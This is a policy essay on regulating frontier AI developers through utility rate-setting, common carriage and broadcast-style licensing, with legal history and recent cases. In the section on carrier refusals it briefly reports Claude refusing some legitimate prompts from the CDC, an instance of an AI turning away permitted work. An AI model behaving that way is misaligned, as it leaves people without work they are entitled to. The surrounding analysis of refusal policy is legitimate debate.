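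A frontier developer under price control would have the same protection. Its investors could argue for a much higher return than a gas company's because AI is a risky business. *Hope* limits how low a regulator may set prices, but it doesn't entitle a company to build whatever it wants.

West Virginia, where Hope was based, also took part in the case. It argued that lower prices would reduce the state's tax revenue and discourage drilling. Douglas considered these arguments at length but rejected them because Congress had not told the commission to weigh them. Translators who expect to lose work to a new model could likewise testify before an AI agency, but the agency might have no power to act on their testimony if its statute didn't tell it to consider lost work.

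### Did commissions lower prices?

Stigler and Friedland, in *What Can Regulators Regulate* (1962), found that electricity prices in the early 1920s were less than 5 percent lower in states with state regulation than in states without it, and the difference was statistically weak. They could make this comparison because about a third of states had not yet introduced state regulation by 1920. They controlled for income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of cheap hydropower. Economists had long assumed that commissions kept prices well below what a monopoly would charge, but nobody had tested this before 1962.

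The result that made the paper famous was wrong. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler and Friedland had miscoded the regulation variable and used the wrong kind of logarithm. With both errors corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and increased output by more than half. The estimate was still statistically weak, so the data support neither the original conclusion nor a confident claim that regulation worked.

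More seriously, Stigler and Friedland were comparing state regulation with city regulation, because utilities in the "unregulated" states generally had contracts with city governments that controlled their prices. *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) reports Gregg Jarrell's 1978 finding that states that adopted regulation early already had low prices, which then fell more slowly than prices elsewhere. Lyon and Wilson used census data from 1902 to 1937 to test whether regulation led to more power plants, which might have made higher prices worthwhile. They found the opposite, and their estimates imply that by 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more private generating capacity without state regulation. The effect varied widely by state, at 195 percent for fast-growing California and 2 percent for New Hampshire.

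This evidence is old and imprecise, but it is a good reason not to assume that a commission lowers prices just because the law requires it to. Separately, the utilities were among the supporters of state regulation.

### Why a guaranteed return encourages spending

A regulated company can have a reason to spend too much on equipment. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, analysed a monopoly whose regulator limits its profit to a fixed percentage of its capital. The company can increase its allowed profit by owning more capital.

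In the standard version of the model, capital costs the company r percent a year and the regulator allows it s percent, which is higher. The company keeps buying equipment until the last dollar's worth brings in only

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how tightly the profit limit binds. This is less than r, so the company buys equipment that costs more than it adds to revenue, and uses too much of it relative to labour and fuel.

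Suppose the shareholders of the utility in the earlier example would accept a return of 8 percent, although the commission allows them 10. Demand at peak hours is growing, and the utility can either build a $200 million substation or pay factories $16 million a year to use less power at those hours. In its first year, the substation would cost customers $15 million in returns and, over a 40-year life, $5 million in depreciation, for a total of $20 million, which is $4 million more than paying the factories. But shareholders would provide half the money for the substation and earn $2 million a year more than they require. Customers would reimburse payments to the factories as an operating cost, with no profit added. The utility will therefore choose the substation unless an intervenor or the commission's staff notices the cheaper option.

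Recent evidence suggests that the incentive is real but overpayment is a much bigger problem. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) studied four decades of rate cases for the major American electricity and gas utilities. Over the past three decades, regulators allowed shareholders returns one to five percentage points above the estimated cost of equity. This cost customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion depending on assumptions. Most of that was excess profit on existing capital. In the latest version, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) associate each additional percentage point of return on equity with 2 to 4 percent more capital.

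They also found that utilities tended to wait longer before starting a new rate case when the existing return favoured them. Regulators approved lower returns in fully litigated cases, although this is only a correlation. An AI agency would face companies that know far more than it does about their own costs, so it would need the staff to contest their figures instead of accepting a convenient settlement.

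Rate-of-return regulation would reward a frontier developer for buying computing power. If shareholders required a 10 percent return and the regulator allowed 12 percent, every extra $1 billion of their money spent on chips would earn them $20 million a year more than they required. Paying researchers to train the same model with fewer chips would earn shareholders nothing extra. People who want AI development to slow down would have good reason to dislike this incentive.

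Averch and Johnson's model also predicts that a regulated company may expand into other regulated markets at a loss, and may drive out competitors whose costs are lower than its own. A regulated AI developer might do this in cloud computing, where its servers would add to the capital on which it earns a return.

The effect on computing might be small. If the relationship for gas and electricity held for AI, a two-point premium would add roughly 4 to 8 percent to a developer's equipment, and developers already expand much faster than that. The incentive also depends on customers having no alternative. Commission approval alone would not let a developer facing real competition collect its full revenue requirement. Return regulation could also help safety, since customers would reimburse the cost of prudent testing and the company would have less reason to skimp on it.

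### Safety rules that the industry writes

Electricity regulation also offers a model for safety rules. After blackouts in the northeastern United States in 2003, Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over the reliability of the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an organisation that grew out of the industry, drafts and enforces reliability standards, which FERC must approve before they become binding on grid operators. FERC can also send a standard back or order the organisation to write one on a particular problem. The standards cover subjects such as cybersecurity and geomagnetic storms.

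In a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Christopher Covino proposed the same arrangement for AI. Developers know the technology best, and he thought they might come to see supervised self-regulation as the lesser of two evils. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could write the standards. Covino accepted that safety advocates would worry about lax rules and self-policing. To address this, he proposed a technically competent government agency with strong oversight powers and a chance for civil society to comment.

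The developers' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no such agency above it. Adding one with FERC's powers would give the public much more control, but the grid has two advantages that AI lacks. A failure at one power company can black out its neighbours, so each company has a strong reason to want the others to follow strict rules. A blackout is also obvious to everyone. A developer that skips a safety test may beat its competitors to market, and outsiders may never learn what the test would have found. An AI agency would therefore need its own inspectors, and probably the power to write a standard itself when the industry's draft is too weak.

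### Public hearings on AI's power supply

The public already has a formal say over one part of AI development, the electricity for data centres. In Florida, a law that took effect in July 2026 declares that unusually large users impose "a disproportionate risk on the other ratepayers" and directs the state's commission to protect those ratepayers. Duke's Florida subsidiary filed its proposed terms for such customers in April, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff* (2026). It then asked to postpone setting the rate. *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's consumer advocate, Walt Trierweiler, told a hearing that the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law. The hearing allowed a lawyer representing the public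 to challenge the company on the record, based on a duty that elected legislators had just created.

Other commissions have taken different approaches. Texas dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave data centres more time to meet deadlines for starting to draw power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Pennsylvania's commission will review how it sets rates, what returns it allows and when large users should have to cut their consumption (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment*).

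The federal regulator FERC approved transmission rules for large users in Duke's Carolinas territory in October. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" but said that consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

These proceedings are mostly about who pays and whether the electricity supply is reliable. A resident who fears what Amazon might train in its new buildings can say so at a hearing, but a commission probably couldn't refuse a power plant for that reason. Even if it did, the company might still train the model by finding electricity elsewhere or moving the training to another state.

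### Which decisions a commission could control

Of the six decisions developers now make alone, a certificate rule best suits the decision to start a very large training run, because the agency can refuse before the developer has spent most of the money. The agency could approve a run without approving everything the developer later does with the model. Congress could require separate certificates for internal deployment, release and publishing the weights, or the agency could attach conditions on all three to the first certificate.

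A rate case would cover access and price, and would give the agency only indirect influence over training. The agency could bar a developer from charging customers for an imprudent training run, but investors could still pay for it.

Utility law can also govern the withdrawal of a service. The Natural Gas Act required companies to get the Federal Power Commission's approval before abandoning a service, and a similar rule could require a developer to get approval before retiring a model that people rely on. Internal deployment can change from week to week, so binding standards like those for the electric grid would probably work better there than a year-long case. The standards could require a developer to test a model and secure its weights before using the model in its own research.

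## Common carriage: the duty to serve everyone on equal terms

Common carriage rules are narrower than electricity regulation because they determine only whom a business must serve and on what terms. English judges imposed them on ferrymen and carters centuries before railways existed, and Congress extended them to American telephone companies in 1910.

### How a business becomes a common carrier

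The Communications Act of 1934 defines a common carrier circularly, as anyone engaged as a common carrier for hire, so judges have taken their tests from older case law. A leading example is the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976). The FCC had ordered cable television companies to lease spare channels to paying customers, and it wanted to stop states from regulating two-way, non-video services on those channels. The Act left common carriage within a state to the states, so the court had to decide whether the cable companies would be common carriers. It held that they mostly would be and ruled against the FCC.

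Under Judge Wilkey's two tests, a common carrier offers to serve all potential users without distinction, and its customers transmit messages "of their own design and choosing". A specialised service can qualify even if few people have a use for it. A business's practice matters more than its legal obligations, and a business that decides case by case whom to serve, and on what terms, is not a common carrier. A company can be a common carrier in some of its activities and not in others.

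These tests make common carrier status partly voluntary. Jansen (1989), in *After NARUC I*, described how communications companies could classify new services as private carriage and so avoid a common carrier's duties. A legislature that wants a duty no company can avoid has to impose it by statute.

Title II of the Communications Act requires a carrier to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges, and without unjust or unreasonable discrimination. A customer can claim damages if the carrier breaks these rules. The carrier may still treat customers differently when the difference is reasonable. A telephone company may charge businesses more than households, but not one bakery more than the bakery next door for the same line. In the 1976 case, the judges accepted discounts for non-commercial users. They also accepted a rule giving part-time users priority on at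 least one channel, because it stopped long-term customers from taking all the capacity.

AI developers come close to meeting the first test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to most of their models at published prices, to almost any business in the countries they serve. The second test is harder for them to meet because a model composes an answer that depends heavily on how its developer trained it, whereas a telephone line delivers the caller's words unchanged. Cloud computing fits better, since customers run software they choose.

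### Broadband and the power of a definition

For two decades the FCC, broadband companies and their critics fought over whether internet providers were common carriers. The dispute depended on two definitions Congress wrote in 1996. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. An "information service" offers the capability to generate, store, transform or retrieve information, among other things. Only providers of the first are common carriers, and broadband seemed to fit both definitions.

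The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) describes the FCC's reversals on how to classify broadband. In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005. In 2015, under President Obama, the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service so that it could impose net neutrality, which forbids providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It returned to the information service classification in 2018 under President Trump, then to the telecommunications service classification in 2024 under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit had upheld both the 2015 and the 2018 decisions, although they contradicted each other, because courts at the time deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

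The Supreme Court had ended that deference by 2025, when the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 order. Judge Griffin reasoned that giving customers the ability to retrieve web pages and films stored on other people's computers is enough to make broadband an information service. The FCC objected that the same logic would cover telephone calls. Griffin answered that a telephone company only transmits what the speakers say, while a broadband customer interacts with stored data.

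The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. In August the public interest groups that had defended the rules decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185 Open Internet Rule*. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) explains that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts. States have more freedom to regulate it. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court declined to block it in 2022.

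A language model fits the definition of an information service much more clearly than broadband does, because it generates and transforms information itself. The FCC's 2024 order treated cloud computing and machine learning as information services, and the Sixth Circuit noted that everyone agreed on that point. The FCC therefore can't make AI developers common carriers under the present statute. Congress would have to pass a new one, and it should name the services it covers so that the duty doesn't depend on how future commissioners read a definition. Congress could also impose only some of the duties of common carriers, as the FCC did in its 2024 order, which left out most of Title II, including price regulation.

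### From social media to AI models

In April 2021 the Supreme Court ended *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a case about President Trump blocking critics on Twitter, because Trump had left office. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a separate opinion, which no other justice joined, saying that legislatures might be able to treat some dominant digital platforms as common carriers and so limit their right to exclude users. He compared the platforms' information infrastructure to a telephone company's wires.

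In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms remove or demote users' posts, and the Texas law called the platforms common carriers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in selecting and arranging other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not override those choices to get the balance of opinion it prefers. Justice Samuel Alito complained that the majority had not dealt with the common carrier argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the protection would still hold if a platform left the decisions to an AI tool.

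In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) doubts that common carriage is coherent enough as a field to settle whether internet laws are constitutional or wise. The doubt is fair, since calling a rule common carriage does not remove a constitutional problem. A developer expresses very little by selling model access to an accounting firm, so a rule about access and price would probably survive a constitutional challenge. A rule dictating what the model says would likely be much harder to defend. An *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices, including its safeguards. If so, Congress could perhaps require Anthropic to accept a customer, but not to remove Claude's safeguards for that customer.

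Recent proposals for AI differ widely in how much of the old duty they would revive. *LLMs should be common carriers* (2026), a post on a personal blog, would let developers charge whatever the market will bear but would give paying customers the right to use the output for any lawful purpose. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) would only bar model providers from holding back competitors through unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* describes a developer's power over applications that compete with its own as a "kill switch". It cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic receives 40 percent of the revenue from API access to foundation models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent.

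### A competitor cut off, and a model for chosen partners

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf is an easy case in principle. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The first reason would almost certainly fail under Title II, because carriers have to serve their competitors. The second could succeed if Anthropic shared out the shortage evenly, for example by lowering every customer's limit by the same percentage.

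A duty to serve everyone is harder to apply to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers' terms usually forbid customers to do this to build a competing model. *LLMs should be common carriers* compares the ban to a telephone company forbidding customers to build competing services on its network. The comparison is weak in one respect, because callers don't get a copy of the telephone network, whereas a distilled model can reproduce much of the original's ability. Its new owner may also leave out the safeguards. Legislators who gave customers a right to any lawful use would have to specify whether that included distillation.

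Some models are not on general sale. In April 2026, after briefing officials at several government agencies, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Choosing partners one by one defeats common carrier status under the 1976 tests. If a statute imposed the duty anyway, Anthropic would have to offer Mythos either to everyone, including attackers, or to nobody outside the company, and defenders would lose their head start either way.

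Congress could address this problem by treating a developer as a specialised carrier, required to serve any organisation that maintains critical software and passes a published security check. A small firm that writes hospital software could then demand access, and appeal if refused, even if nobody at Anthropic had thought of including it. Published criteria would also be useful where the government helps choose the early users.

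### "All lawful uses"

In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, disputed whether a supplier may limit what a customer does with a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

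In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

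Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had punished it without a prior hearing. She also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it, but Katsas's concern still makes sense if it is about behaviour trained into the model. At the hearing in May he had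 said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

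The litigation is about retaliation and procurement, and neither Lin's ruling nor the reported appeal decision relies on common carriage. But a right to "all lawful uses" is very close to what a common carrier owes its customers. If Congress had already made frontier developers common carriers, the department could probably have insisted on that right without threats.

Hegseth's complaint that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations has some force, since nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on warfare. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. But Hegseth's method had no better public mandate. No statute required Anthropic to serve the department on those terms, and Lin found that the company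 had no hearing before the penalty.

Amodei's reply is more troubling for supporters of common carriage. He told the department that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. "Lawful" covers everything legislators have not prohibited, including things they have never considered. A carriage rule would take the decision away from the developer, but where the law has a gap, the customer would make it, not the public.

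### When may a carrier refuse?

The same gap appears with dangerous requests from ordinary users. Asking how a virus might become more transmissible is generally legal. A developer with a strict duty to serve every lawful request would therefore have to answer, and might owe damages if it refused.

Carriage law has always allowed some exceptions to equal treatment. Title II forbids only unreasonable discrimination, and the net neutrality rules let providers slow or block traffic for "reasonable network management". In the 1976 case, the FCC required cable companies to lease channels on a first-come basis and to prohibit gambling and obscenity on them. Restrictions on use are thus compatible with common carriage, at least when a public body writes them.

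In 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal railway regulator, whether its duty as a common carrier required it to quote rates for moving chlorine from Utah to Texas and Louisiana. Chlorine gas can kill people for miles around a leak. The railway argued that buyers could get chlorine from closer suppliers and that the long journeys exposed large cities to unnecessary risk. The board ruled that Union Pacific had to quote the rates. Other federal agencies already regulated the safety of these shipments, and the railway could not use its duty to be careful as a reason to avoid carrying them.

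That answer is tolerable for chlorine because detailed federal rules govern the tank cars and how railways handle them. AI developers have no comparable federal rules on which requests to refuse. If Congress imposed the same duty to serve on them without first creating safety rules, each developer's own policy would be the only protection, and the duty would weaken that policy.

A "reasonable refusal" exception would help, but regulators would have trouble applying it. Developers' automated filters refuse far too many requests for an agency to hear each case, so it would have to judge the developer's general policy. It could ask whether the developer had published the policy, tied it to a specific danger and applied it equally to its own products and its competitors'. These tests would catch a developer that called a rival dangerous just to get rid of it. They would be less useful for deciding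 how cautious a policy should be, which safety experts disagree about.

Equal treatment also causes trouble when a student, a vaccine researcher and a terrorist send the same question. A developer that can't tell them apart has to answer all of them or none. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Carriage law could require this kind of remedy by making developers offer fuller access to any user who proves a legitimate need.

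The effect of such a duty would then depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. If developers had to justify every disputed refusal and pay damages when they lost, they would start answering doubtful requests. Few customers would challenge a refusal if they had to prove it was unreasonable. Wrongly answering a request can also do more harm than wrongly refusing one, because a refused researcher loses time and can appeal, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon. It would be better for a safety regulator to write the list of prohibited uses, with compliance as a complete defence, and to let developers refuse in unforeseen cases until the regulator decides. The public's control over dangerous uses would then come almost entirely from the safety regulator.

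### What carriage leaves to the developer

Apart from access and price, the decision Title II covers best is withdrawal of service. Under section 214, a carrier needs a certificate from the FCC before it cuts off service to a community or builds a new line. Congress attached these permits to carrier status, but they are the same kind of certificate used in electricity regulation, and they could apply just as well to a business that chooses its customers.

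The duty to serve can give developers a reason to keep their best models for their own use, since it begins only when a company offers a service to the public. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to withhold models in this way, and doing so would become more attractive if selling a model meant selling it to every competitor. The public would know less about what a company was doing with a model it withheld.

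Common carriage has had more influence over what other people build. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the FCC allowed customers to attach their own devices to the telephone network as long as the devices didn't harm it, which opened the market to independent answering machines and modems. A similar rule for AI could help thousands of small companies that depend on someone else's model. The rule would do much less for people who object to the model itself. They could complain to the regulator, but they would have to show that the developer had treated a customer unfairly.

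## Broadcast licences and the free speech limit on licensing

The public has a say over American radio and television stations through licensing. A station needs a licence to broadcast, the licence expires, and the FCC is supposed to renew it only if the station has served the public. This makes broadcasting the closest American precedent for licensing a business whose product consists largely of words. Congress specified in the Communications Act of 1934 that stations are not common carriers, so they can refuse airtime to anyone, with a few exceptions such as candidates for federal office.

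### The bargain of 1927

Congress created the system after an earlier one collapsed. Under a 1912 law the Secretary of Commerce issued radio licences, but courts ruled in 1923 and 1926 that the Secretary could not refuse a licence or punish a station for leaving its assigned frequency. Almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, using whatever frequencies they liked, and many drowned each other out.

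The Radio Act of 1927 gave a new Federal Radio Commission the power to refuse licences. A successful applicant could use a frequency free of charge for up to three years. In return, the station had to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress borrowed from utility law, and its owner had to sign away any claim to own the frequency. The 1934 Act moved these powers to the FCC and kept this arrangement. In an interview quoted in Noveck's *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (2026), Brendan Carr, the FCC's current chairman, said that broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people" and owe public service in exchange for airwaves worth billions of dollars.

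Nobody has precisely defined what the public interest standard requires. A court, in an opinion reprinted by the broadcasters' trade association, NAB (1946), called a precise definition "difficult, if not impossible" and said the answer depended on the facts of each case. Both Acts also forbade the regulator to censor programmes, so it had to decide whether a station's output served the public without dictating that output. An early test was the case of John Brinkley, who read out listeners' medical complaints on his Kansas station and prescribed remedies by number, earning a fee from pharmacists on each sale. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930. A court upheld the refusal the next year, reasoning that reviewing what a station has already broadcast is not censorship.

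### From application to revocation

An applicant for a new station had to satisfy the FCC about its citizenship, character, finances and engineering. The Supreme Court ruled in 1945 that if two applicants wanted the same channel, the FCC had to compare them in a single hearing. A 1965 policy statement listed the main criteria, including whether an applicant already owned other media and whether the owners would run the station themselves. These hearings could last for years. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit struck down the preference for owners who managed their own stations, because the FCC had no evidence that such owners gave better service. Four years later Congress replaced most comparative hearings with auctions.

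At renewal, the station had to justify itself again, and until 1996 a rival could apply for its channel, but renewal was mostly paperwork. In a typical order, the FCC (1967) told the head of its Broadcast Bureau to deal with a group of renewals himself, though two commissioners dissented. Two surveys in the *Journal of Broadcasting* counted about 140 stations that lost their licences through revocation or refused renewal between 1934 and 1978, or about three a year in an industry that had grown to several thousand stations. Misleading the FCC was a common reason.

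Incumbent stations are even safer now. Licences last up to eight years, and since 1996 the FCC may not consider a rival applicant unless it has first refused to renew the existing station's licence.

Revoking a licence is even harder for the FCC, because it must hold a hearing and bear the burden of proof. In a renewal hearing, that burden falls on the station. An agency that wants to pressure a licence holder therefore has good reason to do so at renewal.

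### How viewers in Mississippi won a hearing

WLBT was a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. About 45 percent of the people in its main service area were Black. In 1955, when a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People appeared on a network programme, the station cut the programme off and put up a sign blaming cable trouble. It later broadcast a programme supporting segregation and refused to give the other side airtime. The FCC received complaints about the station for years but kept it on the air.

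In 1964 the United Church of Christ, two Black civic leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, and a church at Tougaloo asked the FCC not to renew WLBT's broadcast licence. The United Church of Christ had recorded and analysed a week of the station's programmes. The challengers accused the station of racial and religious discrimination, too much advertising, and breaches of the fairness doctrine, an FCC policy that required stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues.

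At that time the FCC heard objections only from people who claimed economic harm or electrical interference, which in practice meant other broadcasters. It ruled that viewers had no standing to take part. It still took their complaints seriously enough to renew the licence for only one year, with conditions, but held no hearing.

The viewers won in the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Judge Warren Burger called a broadcast licence "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty". The law review note *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal* (1967) explains that he held that responsible representatives of the audience must be able to take part in the renewal proceeding, because the FCC could not properly judge the station's service without them. He also held that the FCC had not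 justified renewing the licence without a hearing.

The FCC held the hearing, and one of the issues it listed was whether WLBT had given a reasonable opportunity for conflicting views to be aired. In 1968 it renewed the licence for a full three years, and the challengers appealed again. In the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ* (1969), Burger found that the FCC and its hearing examiner had been hostile to the viewers and had wrongly put the burden of proof on them. He called the agency's conduct "beyond repair", cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A racially integrated non-profit group ran the station from 1971, and the FCC took until about 1980 to install a permanent owner.

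Viewers won the right to be heard on broadcast licences by beating the regulator in court twice. The 1934 Act required licensing to serve the public interest, but for three decades the right to be heard belonged mostly to licence holders and their competitors. A law that licensed AI models could easily repeat this mistake by giving hearing rights only to "aggrieved" applicants. The law should name the people who can intervene, such as hospital staff or workers whose jobs a model affects.

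The case is less encouraging on speed, because fourteen years passed between the "cable trouble" sign and the loss of the licence. The late remedy was useful because viewers were still watching the same station. A remedy that late would be of little use for an AI model, since hardly anyone would be using the model fourteen years after its release.

### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase argued against the whole licensing system in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). Lawyers justified licensing on the grounds that frequencies were scarce. Coase replied that nearly everything is scarce, including land, labour and paper, and that people normally ration it by price. Stations had interfered with each other in 1926 because nobody had a clear legal right to a frequency. If the government defined those rights and auctioned them, the users who valued them most would buy them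 and the public would collect the money. Under the existing system, the FCC gave away very valuable rights, and the winner could sell the station.

Coase was just as worried about speech, and compared American broadcasting to a country in which a federal commission chose who could publish newspapers in each town. A regulator that judges whether a broadcaster's past programmes served the public will influence what the broadcaster airs next, even if it never bans anything.

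When Coase proposed spectrum auctions to the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether it was all a big joke. The agency held its first auction in 1994.

His argument against comparative hearings is very strong, but an auction only decides who gets a frequency. It would not have helped Black viewers in Jackson, since a segregationist with enough money could have bought the channel. Auctions would do even less for AI safety. The highest bidder for the right to train a model is the company that expects to earn the most from it, and its bid does not reflect the danger to everyone else.

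### Licences as political pressure

Later events supported Coase's worry about speech. In September 1972, President Nixon told aides that the Washington Post would have "damnable" problems because it owned television stations and would have to renew their licences. Challengers, some with ties to Nixon, soon filed against its Florida licences. The Post kept the stations, but only after an expensive fight.

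The pressure was more public in 2025. In September, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered conservatives with remarks on ABC about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Carr told a podcast host, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way", and raised the possibility of action against stations. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed FCC approval for a large takeover, said it would stop carrying the show. ABC suspended Kimmel for several days.

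CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* reports that in April 2026 the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to file for renewal between two and five years before their licences ran out. The order came during a dispute over a Jimmy Kimmel joke that had offended President Trump. Shepardson's *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review* (2026) adds that Trump had pressed the agency to act. The FCC's stated reason, according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026), was that it had been unable to get documents from ABC for an investigation of the network's diversity policies.

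Patton's *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (2026) reports that ABC urged viewers to write in and that more than 140,000 comments supported the stations. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, petitioned the FCC to refuse the renewals, according to Jacobson's *Bozell Seeks FCC Refusal To Renew ABC Station Licenses* (2026). Both sides were using the rights that viewers had won in the WLBT case in 1966, but the review continued.

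ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August. Katz's *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate Against Disney* (2026) describes an October filing in which they argued that the FCC had passed over less intrusive options. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan granted a preliminary injunction against the FCC's review of ABC's licences. She found that ABC would probably prove unlawful retaliation, and that "the extreme, indeed existential, nature of the possible penalty" could frighten an ordinary broadcaster into silence. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) quotes her as writing that the FCC "may not retaliate against or punish" broadcasters "for disfavored speech".

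The FCC had only ordered a review of ABC's licences and had not refused any, but ABC was under review for seven months before a judge stopped it. A frontier developer that needed approval for every major model would probably be more exposed to political pressure than ABC, because it would need the agency's approval every few months, with billions of dollars at stake. A president could ask for a chatbot friendlier to the administration without putting the request in writing.

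Congress could reduce this danger by listing the only grounds for refusal, fixing the dates of reviews and making the agency prove its case before it withdraws an approval. Each limit would also slow the agency's response to an emergency. A narrow emergency power, with a hearing before a judge within days, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Why the courts allowed it, and whether chips are like frequencies

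The Supreme Court has never let the government license newspapers. It allowed broadcast licensing in *NBC v. United States* (1943), a challenge to FCC rules that refused licences to stations with certain restrictive network contracts. NBC argued that the FCC could only prevent signal interference and that the rules violated free speech. Justice Felix Frankfurter answered that somebody had to choose among applicants, since not everyone who wants to use radio can. He added that the case would be different if the FCC had chosen applicants by their political, economic or social views.

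*Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) went further. A Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Court upheld the order unanimously. Justice Byron White reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, a licence holder had no constitutional right to monopolise one, and the rights of viewers and listeners came first. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, but the Court has not overruled *Red Lion*.

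AI resembles broadcasting in that a few companies control most of the computing power that frontier training needs, but the resemblance is probably too weak for Congress to defend AI licences in the same way.

Two stations on one frequency can make each other unintelligible, so the law has to exclude somebody. Training runs in different data centres do not interfere with each other. Manufacturers can also make more chips, while nobody can make more radio spectrum. The government hands out frequencies, but developers buy or rent their chips.

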